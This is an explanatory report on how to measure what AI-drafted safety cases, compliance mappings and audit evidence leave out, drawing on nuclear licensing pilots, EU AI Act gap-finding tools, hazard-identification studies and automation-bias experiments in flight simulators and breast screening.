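# Checking the completeness of AI-drafted safety cases, compliance mappings and audit evidence

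## The documents, the review arrangement and the measures of completeness

Companies that build aircraft systems, medical devices or connected products have to show in writing that their products are safe or lawful. Much of this writing is slow expert work, and engineers have begun to hand parts of it to large language models. The drafts range from hazard lists for medical pumps to licensing documents for nuclear plants. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers from 2023 to 2026 on language models in safety engineering alone. A person normally reviews such a draft before anyone relies on it, and a careful reviewer can strike out what is wrong. Completeness is harder to check because a reviewer who reads only the draft can't see what it leaves out.

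### Three kinds of document

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), the safety case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents.

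An infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient at a set rate, is a small example. Gangopadhyay and colleagues describe one hazardous situation in which the line blocks, the alarm sounds late, and the patient keeps receiving too little of the drug because nobody comes in time. The relevant evidence includes the software requirement for alarm timing, a test of how quickly the alarm responds, and a complaint about a delayed alarm. A safety case for the pump would have to use such evidence to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

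Responsibilities for safety cases vary by industry. The UK Ministry of Defence sets out its own arrangement in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of its online manual for equipment projects. The contractor often writes and maintains the safety case, while a project official with delegated responsibility for safety owns it. A safety committee reviews the summary report, together with an independent safety auditor if the project has appointed one. The duty holder, who answers for the system in use, then relies on the report, and a regulator may too. Under the manual, signing to "agree" a report means agreeing that it fairly represents the current situation "within the scope of knowledge of the signatory", so a committee member can sign in good faith even if the report omits a hazard that nobody on the committee has thought of.

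A compliance mapping is a table that links each requirement of a law or standard to the controls or evidence said to meet it. One row might begin with AC-2(3), an entry in the security catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The entry, as worded in CSF Tools' *AC-2(3): Disable Accounts*, requires an organisation to disable user accounts that have expired or been inactive, and lets the organisation set the time limits. The same row would then give the organisation's response, such as TAMU-CC's *AC-2(3) Account Management*, a rule of Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi that sets the limits at 180 days of inactivity and 24 hours to disable the account.

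Subject-matter experts write most mappings. Compliance staff and auditors often use them to check completeness, by finding which parts of a second standard an organisation has yet to address after meeting a first. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, complain that many mappings merely pair two items. The reader cannot tell whether the items are equivalent, whether they overlap or whether one is a precondition of the other, and has to guess the scope and assumptions the experts had in mind. If the scope is not written down, the reader also cannot tell whether any rows are missing.

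Audit evidence consists of the records an auditor relies on to reach a conclusion. For dormant accounts, the record is an inventory that shows when someone last used each account and whether it still works. Test procedure *5.3* in the published Controls Assessment Specification checks that inventory against a 45-day limit. An account that still works 60 days after its last use fails this test, though it would pass under the university's 180-day rule. The organisation supplies the inventory, the auditor checks it, and customers or regulators rely on the auditor's conclusion. The procedure assumes that the inventory covers the operating system, databases and applications. If the inventory omits the database accounts, the auditor can test every listed account correctly and still miss them.

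### Who does the searching

In this review arrangement, the machine searches the source material and drafts entries, called proposals, and a person rules on each one. Gangopadhyay and colleagues give reviewers five options: accept, reject, edit, merge or split. In their pump example, the reviewer merges the late-alarm proposal with an existing entry on blocked lines, noting that the change in alarm timing adds a new cause and affects the tests already on file. This is a real contribution that took expertise, but it began with an entry the machine had proposed.

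A second program can do part of the checking. In *AspisAI* (2026), a framework for monitoring compliance with several standards at once, a language model proposes links between standards and a fixed set of rules validates them. The rules always give the same verdict on the same proposal, which removes one source of inconsistency. But the model's proposals can differ from run to run, and the rules can't check a link that the model never proposes.

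In the older way of working, an engineer reads the requirements, goes through the records and writes a list before looking at the machine's output. Any item on the engineer's list that is absent from the machine's is then a visible gap. Someone who only reviews the machine's proposals may also notice gaps (an experienced pump engineer would probably notice that an entry on wrong doses was missing), but the procedure doesn't require anyone to look for them, and it saves time largely because reviewers skip that search.

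Commission errors are therefore easier for a reviewer to catch than omission errors. A commission error includes something wrong, such as a row that offers a password-length policy as proof that dormant accounts get disabled. The reviewer can see the row and delete it. An omission error leaves out something that belongs, as when the account inventory is in the company's files but no row cites it. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, which includes compliance audit among its cases, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) write that a surplus proposal wastes some of a reviewer's time, whereas an item that the first stage misses is lost to every later stage.

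Some published figures sound like measures of omission but measure something else. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafted 70 assurance cases (the wider family to which safety cases belong) for a wildfire-monitoring product under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Of the 356 pieces of evidence in the drafts, 307 had a reference to a source document, a "citation coverage" of 86.2%. The paper explicitly describes this as a measure of traceability. It treats the other 49 as useful signs of gaps in the documentation, which they may be, but all 356 are items the model included. The percentage could have been the same if the model had overlooked half the relevant files.

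### Four measures and one example

Lawyers have worked on the same problem in technology-assisted review (TAR), which uses software to decide which documents in a lawsuit are relevant, or which ones people should read. Courts have approved TAR since 2012. Because the opposing party has good reason to ask what the software missed, the field has more than a decade of experience measuring omissions.

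Its measures carry over directly to a compliance mapping. Suppose a company must meet 400 requirements and has gathered 5,000 evidence items: policies, test reports, extracts from logs. Any item might support any requirement, so there are 400 × 5,000 = 2,000,000 possible links. The machine proposes 3,000 of them. Reviewers accept 2,700 and reject 300. The other 1,997,000 links form the excluded pool, everything the machine could have proposed and did not. If the reviewers judged every proposal correctly, the position is this, with *c* for the number of good links in the excluded pool:

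| | Machine proposed the link | Machine did not propose it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link belongs in the mapping | 2,700 | *c* (unknown) | 2,700 + *c* |
| Link does not belong | 300 | 1,997,000 − *c* | 1,997,300 − *c* |
| Total | 3,000 | 1,997,000 | 2,000,000 |

*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) gives the standard formulas for three of the four measures. The fourth, prevalence, comes from the same table.

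- Precision is the share of the items found which do belong: 2,700 / 3,000, or 90%.
- Recall is the share of all items that belong in the document which the process found: 2,700 / (2,700 + *c*).
- Prevalence is the share of the whole collection that belongs in the document: (2,700 + *c*) / 2,000,000.
- The elusion rate is the share of the excluded pool that the machine should have proposed: *c* / 1,997,000.

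Only precision comes out as a number. The other three depend on *c*, and the review produced no information about *c*. A few trial values show how much room that leaves:

| Good links missed (*c*) | Precision | Recall | Elusion rate | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0.135% |
| 300 | 90% | 90% | 0.015% | 0.15% |
| 2,700 | 90% | 50% | 0.135% | 0.27% |
| 10,800 | 90% | 20% | 0.54% | 0.675% |

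Reviewing the 3,000 proposals more carefully would not help. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove the general point. Two companies' machines could make the same 3,000 proposals and their reviewers could reach the same verdicts, even if none of the links in the excluded pool belong in the first company's mapping and all of them belong in the second's. Any method that uses only the verdicts must therefore give both companies the same upper limit on the number of missed links. To be correct for the second company, that limit must be at least the size of the whole pool. The proof applies to methods that must be correct whichever excluded links belong. Someone could set a lower limit if they knew from a source other than the review that, for example, no requirement in the standard ever needs more than ten pieces of evidence.

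A low figure in the elusion column does not imply high recall. In this example, an elusion rate of only 0.135% means that the machine missed half of the good links. The pool is so large, and good links are so rare, that a tiny fraction of the pool can contain as many good links as the reviewers accepted. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari similarly warn that where 1% of a collection is relevant, guaranteeing that missed items make up no more than 0.5% of the collection ensures a recall of only 50%.

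High recall alone is not very useful either. A machine that proposed all 2,000,000 possible links would reach 100% recall, but its precision would fall to the prevalence, and reviewers would again have to check every link.

The table also assumes the reviewers' verdicts are correct. If some of the 300 rejected links were good, the finished mapping lacks those too. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) separates the software's recall from "end-to-end" recall, which counts only items that the software finds and the reviewer then labels correctly. If the software finds 85% of the relevant items and the reviewer labels 85% of those correctly, end-to-end recall is about 72%.

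People who do their own searching also misjudge recall, sometimes badly. Grossman and Cormack recount a 1985 experiment in which David Blair and M. E. Maron had lawyers and paralegals search the documents from a train accident, on 51 separate topics, until they believed they had at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average they had found 20%. Their precision was 79%, and Grossman and Cormack conclude that people often mistake high precision for high recall. The searchers used keywords, and recall varies between keyword searches. Later NIST trials found averages of 57% in 2006, 22% in 2007 and 24% in 2008. A person's search before the machine's draft arrives is therefore valuable as a second look at the sources, but it does not establish how many relevant items exist.

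### Three kinds of population

Recall has a total in its denominator, and whether anyone could ever establish that total depends on what the document is supposed to cover.

The standard has a fixed list of 400 requirements, so anyone can check which have no evidence linked to them. This check is quick and well worth making, but it finds only requirements with no links at all. The 2,700 accepted links average nearly seven per requirement, and the check would miss a requirement that has two links but needs seven.

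Transactions, log entries and user accounts form a recorded population. An auditor can number the records and sample them at random, provided that somebody recorded everything. For this reason, the Controls Assessment Specification makes its dormancy test depend on a separate safeguard, the upkeep of the account inventory. The 5,000 evidence items in the example are also a recorded population. A test report that nobody uploaded would add 400 possible links that are not among the 2,000,000.

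Hazards form an open population, for which no complete list exists. With an infusion pump, harm can come from a wrong dose entry, a misleading alarm, a hurried nurse or an unusually sensitive patient, and from combinations of these that no one has yet seen. Gangopadhyay and colleagues state that they do not aim to prove that hazard identification is complete. They propose to measure "coverage", the share of the items in an expert's own analysis that the system also found, and they caution against treating the expert's analysis as perfect. Coverage is therefore recall against the expert's analysis, and a score of 95% would not be lowered by a hazard that both the expert and the system missed.

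One document can draw on more than one of these populations. Under ASEMS, a safety case should include evidence that the project has met all its safety requirements, which someone can check against a list. It should also include evidence that the set of requirements is valid and results from thorough analysis. Someone checking this can't rely on the list, because they are checking whether the list is right.

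## How machines draft these documents and what they leave out

A drafting system usually works in stages. It splits the source documents into pieces, searches them for material on each topic, gives the best matches to a language model and checks the text that the model produces. An item can be lost at any stage, and most of these omissions can't be detected from the draft alone.

In *From Data to Evidence*, Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear describe one such system in enough detail to trace an item through it. They built the system at Idaho National Laboratory to draft the safety analysis report for the AGN-201M, a small research reactor at Idaho State University. The report has to follow NUREG-1537, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guide that sets out the required topics for each section.

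### From source documents to draft

The collection held about 140 documents, including scanned design papers, licence amendments and equipment tables. The software splits each document into "chunks" at its headings, so that a passage on coolant flow, for example, stays in one piece. Each table becomes a separate chunk. For figures, the software keeps the caption and describes the image only if a vision model is available. Without one, a search can't find values that appear only inside a diagram.

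This produced about 3,800 chunks. The system computed an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what a passage means, for about 2,600 of them. A search by meaning compares embeddings, so it could not directly return the other 1,200 or so.

For each section of the report, the system runs a search by meaning and a keyword search, then merges the two rankings. Each search adds *w* / (60 + *r* + 1) to a chunk's score, where *r* is the chunk's rank and the weight *w* is 1 for meaning and 1.5 for keywords. Suppose a passage ranks first in the search by meaning but shares no words with the query, so the keyword search misses it. If ranks start at zero, the passage scores 1/61, or 0.0164. The 31st chunk on the keyword list scores 1.5/91, or 0.0165, even if the search by meaning missed it, so the top 31 keyword results would all outrank the passage. For one section the system passed along only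 16 chunks, which would have excluded this passage.

The system also relies on current documents, using a superseded version only when they don't supply enough evidence, so it may miss a fact that is still true but isn't in the latest edition.

Before drafting, the system compares the retrieved chunks with each required topic and scores their similarity. A topic counts as covered if at least one chunk reaches the minimum score, which is 0.40 for a system description, 0.35 for a parameter value, 0.30 for a design basis and 0.20 for an analysis result. Otherwise, the system warns the analyst, who can add documents. The score measures only whether a passage is about the topic, so a passage about another reactor's fuel can count as coverage of this reactor's fuel.

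The language model then writes the section from the selected material alone, and the amount it can read at once is also limited. The section on the reactor control system failed because its evidence took up 30,499 of the maximum 32,768 tokens (words or parts of words). The team solved this by cutting the number of chunks from 16 to 4, but the section could then no longer include anything found only in the other 12.

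After drafting, a grounding check compares every sentence with the evidence and flags any whose best similarity score is below 0.30. A second language model can then judge the flagged sentences. The grounding check looks only for errors of commission, and a false sentence can still pass if it closely matches a passage about the wrong reactor. Another scan looks for values that differ between sections. It found three conflicts, including one over the reactor's rated power, but it can't detect a parameter that is missing throughout because it needs two values to compare.

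### Gap markers and the reactor's fuel

After retrieval, only one step deals with omissions directly. The system instructs the model to insert a gap marker wherever it can't address a required topic from the evidence. In the pilot, the full draft of 53 sections took about 90 minutes. Six sections concerned systems that this reactor doesn't have, such as emergency core cooling, and the model drafted the other 47. Of these, 28 contained a total of 201 gap markers.

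Mandelli and colleagues regard the markers as a success, with some reason. The team could see from the markers which topics needed more documents, whereas a human author who lacks a document may write around the gap without mentioning it. The remaining problem is omissions that produced no marker.

When the team reviewed the draft, they found that the model had got stuck repeating gap markers in three sections, one of them more than 180,000 characters long. Two other sections contained factual errors. One described the fuel as highly enriched uranium, when the reactor uses low-enriched uranium, and the other left out the fuel's distinctive composition, uranium dioxide in polyethylene. The paper's summary table counts four critical factual errors, but the text describes only these two sections and does not explain the difference.

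The missing composition shows how a gap marker can fail. According to Mandelli and colleagues, the search had returned general NRC guidance for other kinds of reactor, and the section's instructions were not specific enough to direct it elsewhere. They list the omission among the factual errors found after the run and mention no marker for it. A marker appears when a topic on the template has no evidence. The template probably called for a description of the fuel, and the model wrote one from the passages it had, although they covered the wrong reactors. Polyethylene was probably not a separate topic on the template.

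The team corrected the section by rewriting its search instructions to point to the AGN-201M's own fuel specifications. This worked, but whoever rewrote the instructions had to know already that the fuel description was wrong. The team redrafted nine sections this way and reported no remaining unsupported claims, but that count does not cover omissions.

The paper argues that its system turns the risk of omission from a "silent failure" into a record that people can audit. This is true when the search finds nothing on a topic in the template. The 201 markers do not measure recall, and a more detailed template might have produced more markers from the same documents.

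### Two drafts for a gas-cooled reactor

*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, February 2026) describes a test by another Idaho National Laboratory team on a different design, a hypothetical high-temperature gas reactor. The team used a Microsoft tool to draft one chapter of a preliminary safety analysis. The tool ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, because the government cloud hosting it did not yet allow newer models. For one section, on the plant's major structures, the team also gave the same prompt to two newer models and scored all three drafts from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

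| | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical semantics | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

The GPT-5.2 draft did not mention the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when, for example, power or temperature climbs too high. The draft still received full marks for factual correctness and a 3 for completeness, which the scoring guide defines as adequate. The evaluators discussed the missing system under technical semantics, so the completeness score may not reflect the omission. Either way, the scores alone do not show that a major safety system was missing.

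Claude's 5 for completeness means that the evaluators saw no significant deficiency in one section, but they had no finished document to compare it with. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter original plan. Experts who had not worked on the approved, human-written analysis would have used a checklist to compare it with the machine's version section by section. This comparison was not made because the case study adopted a new template with no public examples, and the approved analysis had a quite different structure. It would at least have listed what the human writers included and the machine left out.

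Sinha Roy and colleagues also changed the Microsoft tool's retrieval settings one at a time and redrafted the section on major structures. With chunks of 300 tokens, the draft focused on the reactor building and neglected the cooling, auxiliary and neighbouring structures. Chunks of 1,200 tokens gave broad coverage but less technical detail than chunks of 600. When adjacent chunks shared no text, the draft did not reliably cover the later structures. With the minimum relevance set to 80%, the draft included figures for wind and snow loads, but at 100% it omitted them. At 20%, it added plausible features, such as secondary control centres, that had no clear basis in the sources.

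These informal comparisons cover one section, and the report mentions repeat runs for only one of the five settings, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Still, a reviewer who received only the draft made at 100% would have had no sign that a different setting would have added the snow loads.

Nuclear safety analysts then read the whole chapter from the Microsoft tool. They found material from other reactor types, including boric acid control, and very few numbers. One complained that the chapter "fails to clearly delineate safety classification or system boundaries". Some of the missing numbers, such as the shutdown margin, were not yet in the engineering documents. Others were in tables and figures that the tool's embedding model could not process. A newer language model alone would not fix that, because it still would not receive the tables. The team had also written the prompts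 without the analysts' help, and the prompts probably missed topics the analysts expected.

The analysts estimated that starting from this draft would take about 50% less time than writing the document by hand. They made this judgment after reading the chapter, and the study did not time anyone finishing it. The 2025 plan had already projected savings of "as much as 50%". The estimate also depends on treating drafting as separate from the safety analysis, which some safety engineers dispute.

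A larger draft followed in March. The US Department of Energy (2026) announced that a tool from the company Everstar had converted a preliminary safety analysis for the same gas reactor into NRC licensing text. The tool produced 208 pages in one day, which the department says would normally take a team four to six weeks. An expert then checked the result for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure. The department says that the tool "comprehensively identified missing or incomplete information", but its announcement gives no count of gaps, errors or omissions, so readers can't use it to check that claim.

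Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) adds details from a department spokesperson. The 208 pages were chapter 5 of an application, and the reviewer considered them comparable to a "Revision 0" document, or first issue. The tool had trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its normal operating range. The spokesperson attributed the draft's incompleteness to its inputs, since a preliminary analysis is unfinished by nature. That may well be right, but only a separate search of the inputs can show whether they lacked a missing fact or the tool overlooked it. Experts had also written the tool's section-by-section requirements, so what it could identify as missing depended on their lists, much as the AGN-201M's gap markers depended on a template. The department still planned to build a reviewing agent and a scoring rubric.

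### Measured omissions in compliance work

None of the nuclear trials produced a recall figure. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did, in a small test on the EU's AI Act. Companies often check their compliance with the Act by filling in questionnaires, and the task was to find the gaps the answers revealed. Two experts labelled 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems and identified 37 gaps. The researchers then compared four methods. The counts below follow from the reported recall figures.

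| Method | Specific gaps found, of 37 | Recall, specific gaps | Recall, compliance areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retrieval | 5 | 13.5% | 100% |
| Retrieval with reranking | 17 | 46.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o with a few examples | 24 | 64.9% | 100% |
| Fixed rules plus a language model | 32 | 86.5% | 100% |

The final column measures whether a method identified the area of a problem, such as logging. The column before it measures whether the method found the specific gap, for example that the company deletes its logs before the legal minimum of six months. Simple retrieval identified every area but missed 32 of the 37 gaps. A vendor could truthfully advertise 100% recall for it, so a recall figure means little unless the reader knows what counted as an item.

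The researchers' own method performed best, but it missed five gaps, and eight of its 40 findings were false alarms. One miss involved a company that said it tracked a standard accuracy measure but computed its metrics "offline only". The software correctly reported that nobody had evaluated the system under live conditions, but it missed a second gap in the same answer, the lack of monitoring in production. The second gap would have been hard for a reviewer to spot, because the correct finding beside the answer gave them little reason to look for another.

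Removing false alarms can also remove real gaps. In one step of the method, a language model rereads all the answers and deletes any gap that another answer seems to resolve. In preliminary tests this cut false positives from 69% to 12%, but at aggressive settings recall fell from 100% to 71%. A reviewer would probably find the shorter list more convincing, since fewer of its entries are wrong.

Driouich and colleagues also had the experts label gaps using the software's own list of gap types. A problem outside that list could not count as a miss, so the 86.5% measures recall only for the listed types. The published algorithm skips questions the company left unanswered, although a blank answer may be the clearest sign of a missing control.

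Commercial and public checking tools have similar gaps. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) compared which parts of the Act such tools cover. Six covered the duties of providers, who develop AI systems, and five covered those of deployers, who use them. Only three covered the assessment of effects on fundamental rights, and three covered registration. A tool with no questions about registration can't report that a company failed to register, however well its language model processes the answers.

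In *From Regulation to Implementation*, Bücheler, Watson and Richards (2026) tested how much a template helps. They had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, produce 800 documents of two kinds. One was a battery passport, which records what a battery contains and has a published list of fields. The other was the assessment that EU data protection law requires before risky uses of personal data. The law gives only four general components for this assessment.

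The battery passports were nearly complete. The data protection assessments always covered some subjects, such as the categories of data, but on average they included compliance mechanisms less than half the time. Some models also left out storage limits or the risk that remains after safeguards. Most models did best when the prompt broke the four components into 21 required items. The fields included also varied between runs. On a scale where 1 means the same fields every time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.51 when the prompt quoted only the law and 0.77 when it listed the 21 items.

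Including every field does not guarantee that a document is complete or technically valid. Every model always included the field for identified risks, but that rate would be the same whether the field listed two risks or twenty. Only 13 of the 400 battery passports passed every technical check on the file. A list of fields helps most where the law fixes the contents, as it largely does for a battery passport.

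Work on security controls is often coarser. *SMSI* (2026) describes earlier research that used word statistics to suggest which families of NIST controls suit an organisation, and concludes that text similarity can support human tailoring but not replace it. AC-2(3), which covers dormant accounts, is one entry in the large access control family. A tool could correctly suggest that family and still leave AC-2(3) out of the mapping, just as simple retrieval found every area of the AI Act but missed most of the gaps.

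### Generated safety cases and hazard lists

Safety cases are harder to score, because two good arguments can use different words and structures. In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang wrote a safety case by hand for the component of a self-driving system that predicts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go. It had 38 elements, including goals, strategies and evidence. They then asked GPT-4o to recreate it, five times with extensive background material and five times without. The drafts averaged 0.386 for exact match and 0.82 for similarity of meaning with the material, compared with 0.014 and 0.212 without it.

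Neither score is a recall rate, so a similarity of 0.82 does not mean that a draft contained 82% of the elements. A draft could omit an important goal and still score well if the rest of its text stayed close to the original. The good result also depended on the researchers' own hazard analysis. The background included material from it, so the model had to arrange known hazards into an argument but did not have to discover them.

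The hand-written case is also a limited standard. Odu and colleagues identified malfunctions by putting the word "wrongly" in front of five of the component's functions, as in "wrongly predicts the future position of an obstacle". Their list omits predictions that arrive too late or never arrive, so GPT-4o would not have been penalized for leaving them out. Baidu's engineers had not reviewed the case either.

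*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on hazard descriptions, using reference answers from industry. Its 3,000 cases come from car projects in which certified engineers had analysed one malfunction, a car producing drive force when it should not. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, received a traffic scenario and described the dangerous event, the harm and the people at risk. Another language model graded the answers against the engineers' versions, and its grades agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 180.

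The models were very good at naming the people at risk, scoring up to 1.0, but none scored above 0.2 on the causal chain and how well it fitted the scenario. In the errors the researchers examined, the models usually kept the malfunction but left out the circumstances, such as a bend, a slippery surface, poor visibility or the surrounding traffic. In one example, the engineers described a car that accelerates on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model wrote that the car accelerates on a straight road and hits the vehicle ahead. The model left out the distance, which is in the printed scenario, but it may never have received the slope, which is not.

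Both details matter because they affect whether a driver could avoid the crash, which engineers judge when they set the required level of safety. The model's sentence is plausible and has the right malfunction, crash and victims, so a reviewer could easily accept it without noticing that the hill is missing. The test supplied the malfunction and the scenario, so it measures what a model omits from a known hazard, not how many hazards it would miss if it had to find them itself.

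*From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a procedure for that open-ended task. An engineer describes the system, the tool derives requirements from the description, and the engineer corrects them before the tool proposes any hazards. This lets the engineer notice early if the description left something out, such as a cleaning task. If the engineer misses the omission, the tool will propose hazards without taking cleaning into account.

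The abstract *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* reports a trial on one limited case of manufacturing where people and machines work together. The structured procedure produced a better list of hazards than an ordinary language model and took less expert effort than the usual workshops, but it "still falls short of expert-only completeness". The abstract gives no figures, so the size of the shortfall is unknown. In the published procedure, engineers remove duplicates from the proposed list, flag irrelevant entries and refine the rest. They may also add hazards, but the procedure gives them no separate method for finding missing ones.

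## How machine suggestions change what human screeners find

An engineer who reviews a machine's list of hazards can add missing ones, but experiments in aviation and medicine suggest that once a machine has pointed to some items, people tend to find fewer of the others than they would have found alone. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on what a machine flags or fails to flag instead of searching for oneself. Much of the evidence comes from flight simulators and breast screening, where researchers can establish what people should have found.

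### Two kinds of error in a flight simulator

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of error in an experiment published in 1999. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), it was the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong advice, but the gauges and the map were always accurate.

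Each student faced 100 events. The aid gave no alert for six of them and a wrong instruction at another six. Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, gives the averages from which this table follows:

| What the aid did | Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct alert | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no alert | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
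| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one.

The aid still improved the overall result because it was right far more often than it was wrong. On average, each correct alert increased correct responses by about 0.13 and each missing alert reduced them by about 0.38, so about three correct alerts offset one missing alert. If the students had behaved the same way with an aid that missed more than about a quarter of events, they would have done worse than with no aid, though they would probably have trusted such an aid less.

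The aided students guessed, on average, that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They expected more omissions than there were and still failed to catch many of them, so blind trust doesn't explain the result. Students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to miss more.

### Why a missing suggestion has an effect

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, use "compliance" for acting on a machine's warning and "reliance" for taking no action because the machine gave none. Too much compliance produces errors of commission, and too much reliance produces errors of omission. They argue that designers are too quick to blame omissions on complacency, and so choose training or stricter procedures when something else is the cause.

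People may search less when a machine has already proposed links, and this can be rational. If the machine in the compliance example missed 300 good links, an unproposed link is only a tenth as likely to belong as one picked at random from the whole collection. An hour spent searching the unproposed links would therefore find a tenth as many good ones as an hour spent searching the whole collection, so a busy reviewer has good reason to do something else. Every other reviewer has the same reason, so the 300 links stay missing. Searching would be more worthwhile if the machine had missed far more, but the reviewer can't tell from the proposals how many it missed.

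Machine suggestions may also change how people judge what they see. Alberdi and colleagues describe a breast screening specialist who sees a moderately suspicious mark. Working alone, the specialist would order further tests to be safe. With software to consult, the specialist waits to see whether it has highlighted the mark, and orders no further tests if it has not. An engineer who half suspects that a test report bears on a requirement might likewise drop the idea if the software has not linked the two. More searching would not prevent this error, because the person has already found the item.

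False alarms can make screeners miss real problems. Dismissing them takes time away from the rest of the search, and screeners can easily dismiss a true alert when it appears among obviously false ones. *The message matters*, a study of how software words its advice to people searching for cancers, summarises earlier experiments in which people missed more cancers when the software highlighted the wrong part of an image than when they had no software.

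### Experiments with mammograms

In breast screening, specialists called readers examine mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to call a woman back for tests. Their sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of cancers they catch. Their specificity is the share of healthy women they do not call back.

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 readers 60 sets of mammograms along with the output of detection software. Thirty sets showed cancer, and the researchers chose these so that the software was wrong on half of them. The results were unexpected, so the team had another 19 readers examine the same images without the software. The readers with the software caught significantly fewer cancers, and the difference was greatest for cancers the software had failed to mark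 correctly. Some of this difference may come from the readers themselves, since each study used different people. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) add that the effect could appear even in readers who said they mistrusted the tool.

An average over many readers can hide this kind of harm. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed decisions by 50 readers on 180 mammograms, made with and without software. The software helped readers who were worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue, and hindered the best ones. A manager who assigns the strongest expert to review a machine's draft may therefore be choosing the person whose judgement would suffer most from seeing the draft before forming their own view.

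Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

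| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, that its error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment measured how readily radiologists accept a wrong rating, and it provides less evidence about what they overlook when a machine makes no suggestion.

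The first two studies used detection programs that predate modern AI, and the third used no detection program, so as evidence about software they are now mainly of historical interest. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a current commercial AI tool. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, the same cases with it. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

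The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze on a point only slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that each fixation was also slightly shorter, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Readers' decisions changed much more than their gaze did, so they may well have looked at many of these cancers and dismissed them.

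Among healthy women whose images the tool had wrongly marked, readers also called back fewer with AI than without it, raising specificity from 21% to 39%. In one example, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone, but only two did when they could see the tool's three marks, which had low suspicion scores of 10% to 35%. Readers seem to have become more reluctant to act in general, which fits a higher threshold for suspicion better than careless searching. The study can't establish the size of the effect in ordinary screening, though, because it had only ten readers, always put the unaided round first and used a set in which the tool missed 35% of the cancers.

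RSNA (2025), the radiological society that publishes the journal *Radiology*, announced an eye-tracking study with a more favourable result, in which AI improved radiologists' accuracy and helped them give more attention to suspicious areas. This shift of attention helps when the AI marks the right areas, but it could do harm when a cancer lies elsewhere.

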